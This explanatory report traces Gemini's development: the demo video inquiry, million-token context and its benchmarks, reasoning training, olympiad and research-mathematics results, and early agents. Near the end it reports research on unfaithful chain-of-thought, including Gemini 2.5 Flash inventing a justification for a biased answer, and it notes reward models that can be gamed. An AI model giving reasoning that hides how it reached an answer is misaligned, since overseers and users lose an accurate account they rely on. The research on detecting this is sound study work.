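The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. In September 2024, BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* announced that Google had agreed to remove the standalone video from search results and to show it only together with the post that explains how it was made. The division closed the case without ruling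 on whether the video was misleading. According to Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that the video would mislead people who saw it together with the post.

### When users could have such a conversation

A week after the launch, Google opened Gemini Pro to outside developers, who could then type questions about still pictures, as Google's staff had actually done to make the video.

Live conversation took longer, with developers waiting about a year for something like the interaction in the video and users of the Gemini app waiting about 16 months. Google introduced Gemini Live, a voice mode in the app, for paying subscribers in August 2024. In December 2024 it gave developers an experimental service that let Gemini 2.0 Flash take in live sound and video, and in spring 2025 it added live camera sharing to the app. By April 2026, Google had Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which took in speech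 and camera images in real time. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk, describes its conversations as full-duplex, meaning the model can listen and speak at the same time.

Google labelled its next big demonstration of this kind more clearly. In May 2024 it showed a video of Project Astra, a prototype assistant that responds to speech and a phone's camera, and said it had filmed each of the video's two parts in real time and in a single take. Visitors to its developer conference that month could also test the prototype. Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates* describes a drawing game much like the duck scene, in which Astra did not guess when it had seen only a circle. Astra did less well in *Putting Gemini to the Test*, whose writer drew a simple map of Washington, D.C., with the Anacostia River running through it. Astra struggled to recognise the map and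 first described a blue line with a squiggle.

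## How did Gemini 1.5 reach a million tokens, and how well does it use them?

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, ten weeks after Gemini 1.0. Its context window of up to one million tokens was about 30 times as long as its predecessor's. Google has explained little about how it achieved this. The model almost always found a single planted fact in a text of that length. It did much worse when it had to tell similar passages apart or infer a connection the text did not state. Later Gemini models improved on such tests but still got most of the hardest questions wrong at a million tokens.

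### What Google announced

Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mid-sized model. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that it performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra while using less computation. It also beat 1.0 Pro on 87% of the benchmarks Google used in development.

Google first offered the long window as an experiment. The standard version took 128,000 tokens, and a limited group of developers and business customers could try up to a million for free. Google warned them to expect slow answers. It had tested up to ten million tokens in research. Before Gemini 1.5, the longest window of any publicly available model was 200,000 tokens, according to a developer post by Google (2024).

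A million tokens can hold more than 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio or an hour of video. In one demonstration, Google gave the model the 402-page transcript of the Apollo 11 mission and asked about particular quotes and events. In another, Google gave it a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton and a simple line drawing, and the model identified the matching scene. The clips in the developer post carried the label "Video sped up for demo purposes", which was clearer than the notices on the December video.

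The figures for code are less consistent. The announcement gave the capacity as over 30,000 lines but also described a prompt of more than 100,000 lines. Google Cloud's *Long context* gives 50,000, assuming 80 characters per line. All three can be true because lines of code vary in length.

The one-hour video limit comes from the number of tokens each frame uses. Google's software left out the sound and used 258 tokens per frame, so an hour of video at one frame per second took about 929,000 tokens. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that later models could use 66 tokens per frame, which made room for about three hours.

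In May 2024 Google added Gemini 1.5 Flash, a distilled model with the same million-token window. It later extended 1.5 Pro's window to two million tokens. The experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro of February 2025 also had a two-million-token window, but Google went back to one million for 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Neon kept that size, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Since 2024, Google has improved how well its models use the window rather than lengthening it.

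### Why a long context is expensive

With full attention, a transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 32,768 tokens, the window of Gemini 1.0, contains about 537 million such pairs. A text of a million tokens contains about 500 billion, roughly 930 times as many, and the model compares them in every attention head of every layer. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, in this case about 30 times, so attention takes up a larger share of the total as the text gets longer.

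The other problem is memory for the stored keys and values. Google has not published Gemini's dimensions, but an invented model shows the scale. Suppose it has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. One token then needs:

64 layers × 8 heads × 2 (key and value) × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

That is about 262 kilobytes per token. For a single user, a text of 32,768 tokens takes up 8.6 gigabytes, and a million tokens 262 gigabytes. If all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, as in Gemini 1.0, a million tokens take up only 33 gigabytes.

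After waiting for the model to process a long prompt, the user also gets the answer more slowly, because the chips reread this store for every new token.

### Mixture of experts

The one architectural change that Google named was a switch to a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of the network's parameters. A layer usually has two parts, an attention step that gathers information from other tokens and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A typical mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router:

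1. The router computes a score for each expert, based on the token's current vector.
2. The software sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores.
3. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses two, the layer does 1/32 of the expert computation it would do if every token used all of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters for the same amount of computation per token. All the experts still have to be in memory, since different tokens use different ones. The router is trained with the rest of the model, so an "expert" need not correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry.

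Later Gemini models kept the sparse mixture-of-experts design, in which only some experts process each token. Gemini Team describe the 2.5 models this way, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same architecture for that model.

### What Google did not disclose

A mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token, but not the number of token pairs or the memory needed to store keys and values, so it does not by itself explain the million-token window. Pichai and Hassabis attributed the window only to "a series of machine learning innovations".

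Google did not say how many layers or experts the model had, whether all its layers used full attention, or how it had trained the model on long texts. Known ways to make long texts more practical to process include spreading one text over many chips, sharing keys and values between heads, and having most layers attend only to nearby tokens. Google may have used any or all of these. The report on Gemini 2.5 is no more specific, attributing that generation's better handling of long texts to "new modeling advances" and better data.

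### Finding a needle in a haystack

Google's main evidence that the model could use its window was the needle-in-a-haystack test. A tester hides a short statement, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it, repeating this with texts of different lengths and with the needle in different places. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens.

This result was a real achievement, because a model that lost track of the middle of its context would fail the needle-in-a-haystack test, but the test is easy in three ways. The needle stands out because it is usually unrelated to the text around it. The question often repeats words from the needle, so the model's attention heads can find it by an almost literal match. The answer is also in one place, so the model does not have to combine information. A word processor's search function could pass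 many versions of this test, so passing it does not show that a model understands the text.

Google also reported a more demanding test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, with a grammar book in its context window. So little Kalamang text exists that the model could hardly have learned the language in training. It had to combine vocabulary and rules from different parts of the book. According to Google, it translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

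### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a test by researchers at LMU Munich and Adobe, removes the literal match between the question and the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence states that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden and use it to find the hidden sentence among thousands of unrelated ones.

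Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 92.6% of these questions correctly in short texts but only 48.2% at 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 84.7% to 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o also fell, from 99.3% to 69.7%.

The researchers also calculated an "effective length" for each model, the longest text at which it kept at least 85% of its short-text score. For Gemini 1.5 Pro this was 2,000 tokens, a thousandth of its advertised two million. That figure applies to one deliberately difficult kind of question, so it does not mean the rest of the window was useless. But 1.5 Pro had trouble with such questions even at 32,000 tokens, the full window of Gemini 1.0.

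### Telling similar passages apart

The test Google has reported most consistently is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. Some of the requests are identical, so the conversation might contain eight different poems about penguins. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the sixth. The score measures how closely its output matches the original text.

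Here the model has to keep track of the poems' order as well as find them. A model that found all eight but picked one at random would be right only 12.5% of the time.

The Gemini Team also used LOFT, a test in which the model must pick out the documents relevant to a query from a collection that fills its context window. The table shows Google's own results for both tests. The Gemini 3 Pro scores come from a comparison table that Kellogg (2025) copied in *Bluesky Thread*.

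| Model | LOFT, up to 128,000 tokens | LOFT, 1 million | MRCR with 8 needles, up to 128,000 | MRCR with 8 needles, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.3% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.9% | 47.1% | 26.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.0% | 7.6% | 19.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.1% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 16.4% |
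| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 77.0% | 26.3% |

The 128,000-token figure covers texts of all lengths up to that limit, including short and easy ones, while the one-million-token figure covers only texts of exactly that length. A model's score at exactly 128,000 tokens is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

Even so, the scores at one million tokens are poor. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which found a single needle 99% of the time, did no better on MRCR than a model that located the eight passages and guessed among them. Gemini 3 Pro, almost two years later, scored about twice as high but still failed on most of the task. The advertised window is also a poor guide to how well a model uses long inputs. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted a million tokens, but at that length did far worse on LOFT than the older 1.5 Flash.

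Some of the progress may not carry over to other long-text tasks. The Gemini Team wrote that they had targeted LOFT, MRCR and a video benchmark when improving the 2.5 models. This was reasonable, since LOFT and MRCR resemble things that users want, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of general ability.

### Have rivals caught up?

Google's lead in context length over its main American rivals lasted little more than a year. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which also accepts a million tokens. That summer the Gemini Team wrote that 2.5 Pro was the only model in their main comparison to support such lengths, but that comparison left out GPT-4.1. They included GPT-4.1 only in their video tests, where Google still had a clear lead. On a set of questions about hour-long videos, 2.5 Pro scored 81.0%, 1.5 Pro 72.2% and GPT-4.1 56.8%.

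Gemini has not held a consistent lead on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the eight-needle test, within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That November Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0%, against 61.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 47.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three months later, Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its score as 84.9%, with the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI level or about a point behind.

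Rivals have matched the size of Google's window, and by February 2026 at least one, Anthropic, made better use of it. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 that month, Anthropic reported a score of 76% on an eight-needle MRCR test at a million tokens, while Google reported 26.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each company ran its own test, and the texts may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

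### What long prompts cost, and what app users get

Google passes some of the expense of long prompts on to customers. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists a price for Gemini 3 Pro of $2 per million input tokens for prompts under 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. The price of output rises from $12 to $18 per million tokens. At those rates, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 20 cents and one of 900,000 tokens costs $3.60, excluding output.

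A customer who asks several questions about the same document can save money through caching. Google stores the processed prompt, so the model doesn't have to process it again for each question, and charges less for the cached tokens. Google raised this discount to 95% for Gemini 4 Argon, as Artificial Analysis noted at the launch.

Another way to save is to put less into the window. In September 2026 Google introduced a method for some of its Flash models in which the model retrieves transcripts, frames or audio clips from a video as needed. For long videos, this uses up to 88% fewer tokens than loading everything at the start. It also reduces the irrelevant material that the model could mistake for the answer, but it only works if the model retrieves the right parts.

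People who use the Gemini app may get a smaller context window than developers do. Google advertises up to a million tokens, or 1,500 pages, to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans. In June 2026, Android Authority reported complaints that the app stopped using earlier parts of a conversation long before reaching that limit. One user estimated that a chat kept only about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, even though the app could take in a huge file with the first prompt. It is hard to tell from outside Google whether the app dropped the earlier messages or the model had them and failed to use them.

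### From 64,000 to a million tokens of output

For most of Gemini's history, the models could accept far more tokens than they could produce. Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 produced at most 8,000 tokens per response, and Gemini 2.5 raised the limit to 64,000. It was still 64,000 for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* in August 2026. Gemini 4 Argon then raised it to a million. Huxiu's *Google 发布 Gemini 4 Argon 旗舰模型，主打长上下文编程与网络安全，定价低于竞品* (2026) called this the largest output limit of any publicly announced commercial model, compared with 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

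A model can process many tokens of a prompt at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, writing a million tokens would take almost three hours. It would cost $10 at Argon's introductory price, which was half the standard price. A mistake early in the output can also affect everything after it, because the model's earlier text becomes part of its context.

The full million is available only in theory, because the input, the thinking and the answer share one window of 1,048,576 tokens, as 杨 (2026) explains in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. A programmer who loads 900,000 tokens of code leaves about 149,000 for the model's reasoning and answer together, which is still more than twice the old limit.

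Most users probably benefit from the higher output limit through longer thinking, since few people want an answer as long as several novels. Argon writes a great deal to reach its results, averaging 62,000 output tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Some tasks involve several responses, so the average does not show how often a single response would have hit the old limit.

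A high output limit also does not mean that a model will write at length when asked. In *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described repeatedly asking Gemini 3 Flash for very long documents, including one of 20,000 tokens. The model's limit was 65,536 tokens, but it stopped at around 3,000 each time, and the API recorded a normal ending rather than a cut-off. If the user's account is right, the documents were short because of the model's tendency to stop early, which comes largely from training, and raising the limit would not have made them longer.

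## How did Gemini models come to reason before answering?

In December 2024, Gemini models began to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which Google calls thinking. OpenAI had introduced the approach three months earlier with its o1 model. Google first tried it in a separate experimental model, then built it into Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Later that year it added Deep Think, a mode that follows several lines of reasoning at once. By December 2026, an unreleased Gemini 4 model had proved a number theory prediction that had been open for 42 years. Thinking has improved models' recall of facts much less, and the reasoning shown to users does not always match how the model reached its answer.

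### From o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Earlier Gemini models began their answer as soon as they had processed the question. Users could ask for step-by-step reasoning, but this did not reliably help, as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's MMLU results showed. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and o1 did better the longer it reasoned.

Google responded with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental version of the mid-range 2.0 Flash, released on 19 December 2024. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, wrote that it used techniques pioneered in o1. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*, quoted Google's documentation, which described a model trained to generate its "thinking process" as part of the response. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024) describes a demonstration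 in which the model solved a puzzle about a photograph of four billiard balls by working out that the picture had to be flipped. *Gemini Thinks Faster* reports that an update in January 2025 improved the model's reasoning, lengthened its context window, and narrowed the gap with o1 and with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Until Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers still had to choose between an ordinary model and a thinking one. The Gemini Team trained 2.5 Pro to think in every domain, so it could also reason about images, sound, video and long documents.

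### Training on problems with checkable answers

Models learn to reason this way mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests.
3. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

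Nobody has to write example solutions. If attempts that double-check a result succeed more often, the model learns to double-check. The checker is also harder to exploit than the reward model Google used for Gemini 1.0, which was based on human ratings, because a model can learn to give answers that raters like but that are wrong.

For Gemini 2.5, the Gemini Team used more computing power for reinforcement learning than before and focused on such verifiable rewards and on scores from other models. The team did not publish the training problems, the exact algorithm or the amount of computation, so the three steps above describe the general method, and Google's may differ in detail.

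When the checker tests only the final answer, this method also rewards a model for reaching the right number through a bad argument. This matters much more for a mathematical proof, where the argument is itself the answer, than it does for a sum.

### Why longer reasoning helps

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to answer 47 × 86 immediately must get the first digit right in one pass through the network. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, both results are in its context window, so it only has to add them to get 4,042. Each extra token adds another pass. Gemini 2.5 can make tens of thousands of passes before it starts its answer, which also lets it detect a mistake and try another approach.

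By default, the model sets the length of its own thinking. Developers can limit it with a thinking budget, the number of tokens the model may use for thinking. When the Gemini Team raised the budget step by step, accuracy rose on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

The extra accuracy makes answers slower and also more expensive, since Google charges for thinking tokens as output. At Gemini 3 Pro's price of $12 per million output tokens, 20,000 tokens of thinking add 24 cents to a question. That is cheap for finding a serious software fault but far too much to spend on each of a million emails that need sorting. Gemini 4 Neon gives developers a similar but simpler choice among four thinking levels.

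### What the Gemini 2.5 report disclosed

The technical report on Gemini 2.5, published in mid-2025, describes Google's hardware in more detail than its training methods. Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, spread over multiple data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. With its earlier software, Google would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines each time. The new system dropped the faulty group of chips, lost tens of seconds, and continued training at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered.

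Google also automated the search for chips that silently return wrong numbers. The system immediately repeated any training step that looked suspicious and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault. Finding the faulty machine took minutes, whereas before it could take many hours.

The Gemini Team distilled 2.5 Flash from a larger model. Storing the larger model's probability for every possible next token would take too much space, so they kept probabilities for only a limited number of tokens at each position.

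The scores below show where the models stood in mid-2025. Most of the rival models' scores come from the companies that made those models, and all the other scores come from Google.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 17.5% | 29.7% | 72.0% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 75.5% |
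| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 58.1% | 65.2% | 82.8% | 86.4% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 51.1% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified, one attempt) | 22.3% | 21.4% | 48.9% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 72.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 54.0% | 48.6% | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had caught up with OpenAI's o3 in mathematics and science. It was well behind at fixing software, although each company used its own set-up for that test. Thinking does not explain all the progress since 1.5 Pro, because the 2.5 models were already considerably better right after pre-training.

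The last row is an exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than twice as high as 2.0 Flash in mathematics but slightly lower on factual questions. This makes sense, since reasoning helps a model calculate but can't supply a date it never learned. More thinking can even make factual answers worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a test in which 2.5 Flash had to give the amount of a bail bond, but only if it was sure. With a budget of 256 tokens, it used up the budget and said it did not know. With a larger budget, it wrote that it seemed to be "getting confirmation" and confidently gave a wrong figure.

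### Five attempts instead of one

A model can also spend extra computation on several separate attempts. Suppose each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, and the software takes the majority answer of five. The majority is right if three, four or all five attempts are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68% if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same parameters and tend to share the same misunderstandings. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority vote of five attempts is right 99% of the time on the easy half and only 16% on the hard half. Overall accuracy falls slightly, to 58%, because voting amplifies the common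 error on hard questions.

In this second example, at least one of the five attempts is right for 92% of the questions. A perfect judge of the attempts would get all of those right, while a vote gets 58% of the questions right. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on recognising a good attempt. Voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look completely different.

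### Deep Think

Google announced Deep Think in May 2025. The Gemini Team describe it as producing multiple hypotheses and critiquing them before answering. Google has not said how many lines of reasoning it follows, or how it compares and combines them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that Google gave the model extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data. Deep Think could write up to 192,000 tokens, three times the limit of 2.5 Pro.

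It scored higher than 2.5 Pro on every reasoning test on the card, with 99.2% against 88.0% on AIME and 34.8% against 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Its AIME score left almost no room for improvement, so Google needed a harder mathematics test.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. About 8% win gold.

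In July 2025 an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) perfectly, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold that year. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it worked from the official problem texts within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the coordinators found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

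Google prepared Deep Think for the IMO by giving it access to a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and adding general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. The IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not examine the system that produced them, so Google is the only source for the claims about timing and working without human help.

In 2024, Google had entered two very different systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then needed two to three days, but any proof that passed the check was certain to be valid. Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within hours, but people had to read them to know whether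 they were right.

OpenAI had announced its own gold-level result two days before Google. Its experimental model had also scored 35 points, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that it solved the same five problems as Google's and failed on the same one. Instead of taking part in the official grading, OpenAI had asked three former IMO medallists to mark the proofs. Hassabis wrote on X that Google had waited because the IMO's board wanted AI companies to hold back until experts had verified the results and the students had received due recognition. OpenAI replied that it had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had requested.

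Google's subscribers got a different version of Deep Think from the gold-medal system. The subscriber version, described in the August model card, scored 60.7% on the same problems, enough for bronze. This was almost double Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6%, even though 2.5 Pro's score came from the best of 32 attempts and Deep Think's from one.

### Deep Think in 2026

Doshi (2025), a product director at Google, announced a version of Deep Think based on Gemini 3 in December 2025, and a major upgrade followed in February 2026. The upgrade raised its score from 45.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists lower scores on that test for Claude Opus 4.6 (68.8%) and GPT-5.2 (52.9%). On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the February version scored 48.4%, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.6.

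The February version scored 81.5% on the 2025 IMO problems, against 71.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.3% for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls this gold-medal level, although 81.5% is about 34 points, one short of the 2025 gold threshold. The solutions had been online for seven months by then, so this score is weaker evidence than the result from the contest. The gap between the two Gemini 3 systems is still large, and on proofs, how Google used the model mattered more than which generation it was.

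### From contest problems to new theorems

In February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think was solving professional research problems under the direction of mathematicians and scientists. Unlike contest problems, which have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, research problems may have no short solution, and nobody can look up the answer.

Google built an agent called Aletheia on Deep Think. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia writes a solution, checks it for errors, corrects it and repeats this until the result seems reliable. It uses Google Search to verify that the theorems it cites exist. Aletheia produced one research paper without human intervention. Google also ran it on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four on its own.

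*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies, gives Deep Think the strongest praise, calling it a genuine, expert-level collaborator. In one example, it found a theorem from a distant field that got researchers past an obstacle in geometry. Because the paper collects successes, it cannot show how often the model failed. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), which describes a project in mathematical physics, is more mixed. Deep Think wrote an excellent initial proof, which became the plan for 10,000 lines of Lean code. Anthropic's Claude Code then did the formal work, and the mathematician in charge did not find Gemini "terribly useful" after the first step.

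Lean also makes it possible to pick out the correct proof among many attempts, because it can check each one with certainty, so one success among thousands of failures is enough. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system described in *Science* in October 2026, writes proofs in Lean and revises them using the checker's error messages. 张 (2026), in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, reports that the system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for more than 50 years, and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The simplest version, which consisted mainly of a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computation for the harder ones. This suggests that much of the ability now lies in the general model, and that the specialised components mostly save computation.

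Google's most important result came on 2 December 2026, when an internal version of Gemini 4 proved part of the Cohen–Lenstra conjectures, a set of predictions from 1984 about how unique factorisation fails. Every ordinary whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes. Adding the square root of −5 to the number system gives 6 two factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and neither breaks down further. For each such system, mathematicians measure the failure with a finite collection of elements called the class group. The new theorem concerns the elements that give the identity, the group's equivalent of the number 1, when five copies are combined. The number of these elements in a class group is always 1, 5, 25 or another power of five. Its average over all the systems made with the square root of a negative number is exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra had predicted.

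Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for three in 1971, but for five they could not even show that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The proof is 191 pages long, and Google's system also wrote its main theorem in Lean, where it passed verification. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the discovery to Cogentic, a system that coordinates many agents, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used a second version of Aletheia. A few days earlier, Google researchers had used Gemini 4 to help prove the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture, another problem open for decades.

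### Does the visible reasoning show how Gemini reaches its answers?

Users of Gemini's thinking models normally see a summary of the reasoning rather than the full text, and even the full text can be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one of them, and its explanations may show how the reasoning obscured the contradiction.

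In one example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the same reasoning should have led to "yes", but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. The model seems to have leaned towards "no" and produced an argument to support it.

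Such cases have become rare in the better models. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors followed a general leaning towards "yes" or "no". By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro was unfaithful on 6.54% of pairs and 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, or seven pairs. Three of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, though the model with the lowest rate was Anthropic's. The test can reveal unfaithful reasoning but cannot rule it out, because a model can answer every pair consistently and still give reasons that played no part in its answers.

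Task difficulty probably matters more than the average rate. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, accept in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without it. They argue that on a hard task the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, so the steps must contain information about how it got there. For example, a model that cannot compute 47 × 86 in one pass has to write down the partial results. This does not guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Shah and Farquhar expect that people usually can, because models learned to write from human text, but they are also preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

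## How did Gemini models become agents?

Google launched Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and presented it as a model made for agents. It showed three prototypes: the live assistant Astra, the coding agent Jules and the browser agent Mariner. Astra and Jules led to products, while Google closed Mariner after 17 months. Gemini agents trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic on most measures until autumn 2026. They then came close to the best on several independent tests, but remained well behind on the hardest professional tasks.

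### The loop behind an agent

A language model cannot open a file or click a button by itself. To let it act, developers connect it to a program, often called a harness, that carries out actions for it. An agent repairing a software fault works like this:

1. **Observe.** The harness puts the goal, a list of tools and the latest information, such as an error message, into the model's context window.
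2. **Decide.** The model reasons about what to do next.
3. **Call a tool.** The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open a certain file or run the tests.
4. **Read the result.** The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the context.
5. **Repeat.** The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

A long task needs very reliable steps. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing a 50-step task is then 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the chance rises to 78%, and even a 200-step task has a 37% chance. Cutting the error rate to a quarter therefore lets an agent attempt tasks about four times as long with about the same chance of success.

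Real agents can do better than this, because a failed test may lead the model to correct its last change. They can also do worse, because a false statement stays in the context and can cause further mistakes.

### Gemini 2.0 and its three prototypes

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai described agentic models as ones that think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision". The first model of the generation, 2.0 Flash, could call Google Search, run code and use functions that developers supplied. Subscribers also got Deep Research, which researches a topic on the web and writes a report. This was a lower-risk first task for an agent than making purchases, because a mistake led to an error in the report.

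Project Astra could now use Search, Maps and the image-recognition tool Lens, and it kept up to ten minutes of a session in memory. Google brought Astra's live camera sharing to the Gemini app in 2025, but Astra itself remained a research prototype.

Project Mariner operated websites through a Chrome extension. It could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, but Google said it was slow and not always accurate. If a typical task took ten steps, that score would imply about 98.2% reliability per step, and a 50-step task would succeed about 41% of the time.

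In May 2025 Google offered Mariner to American subscribers of its most expensive plan and let it work on up to ten tasks at once. Google shut the service down a year later. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that Google was moving many of Mariner's features into other products, including the Gemini API. According to the website Claw Times, WIRED had reported in March that Google was reassigning Mariner staff to "higher-priority projects". Mariner probably had a disadvantage against agents that work with code, because it relied on screenshots and had to interpret a new one after every click, whereas a command returns exact text.

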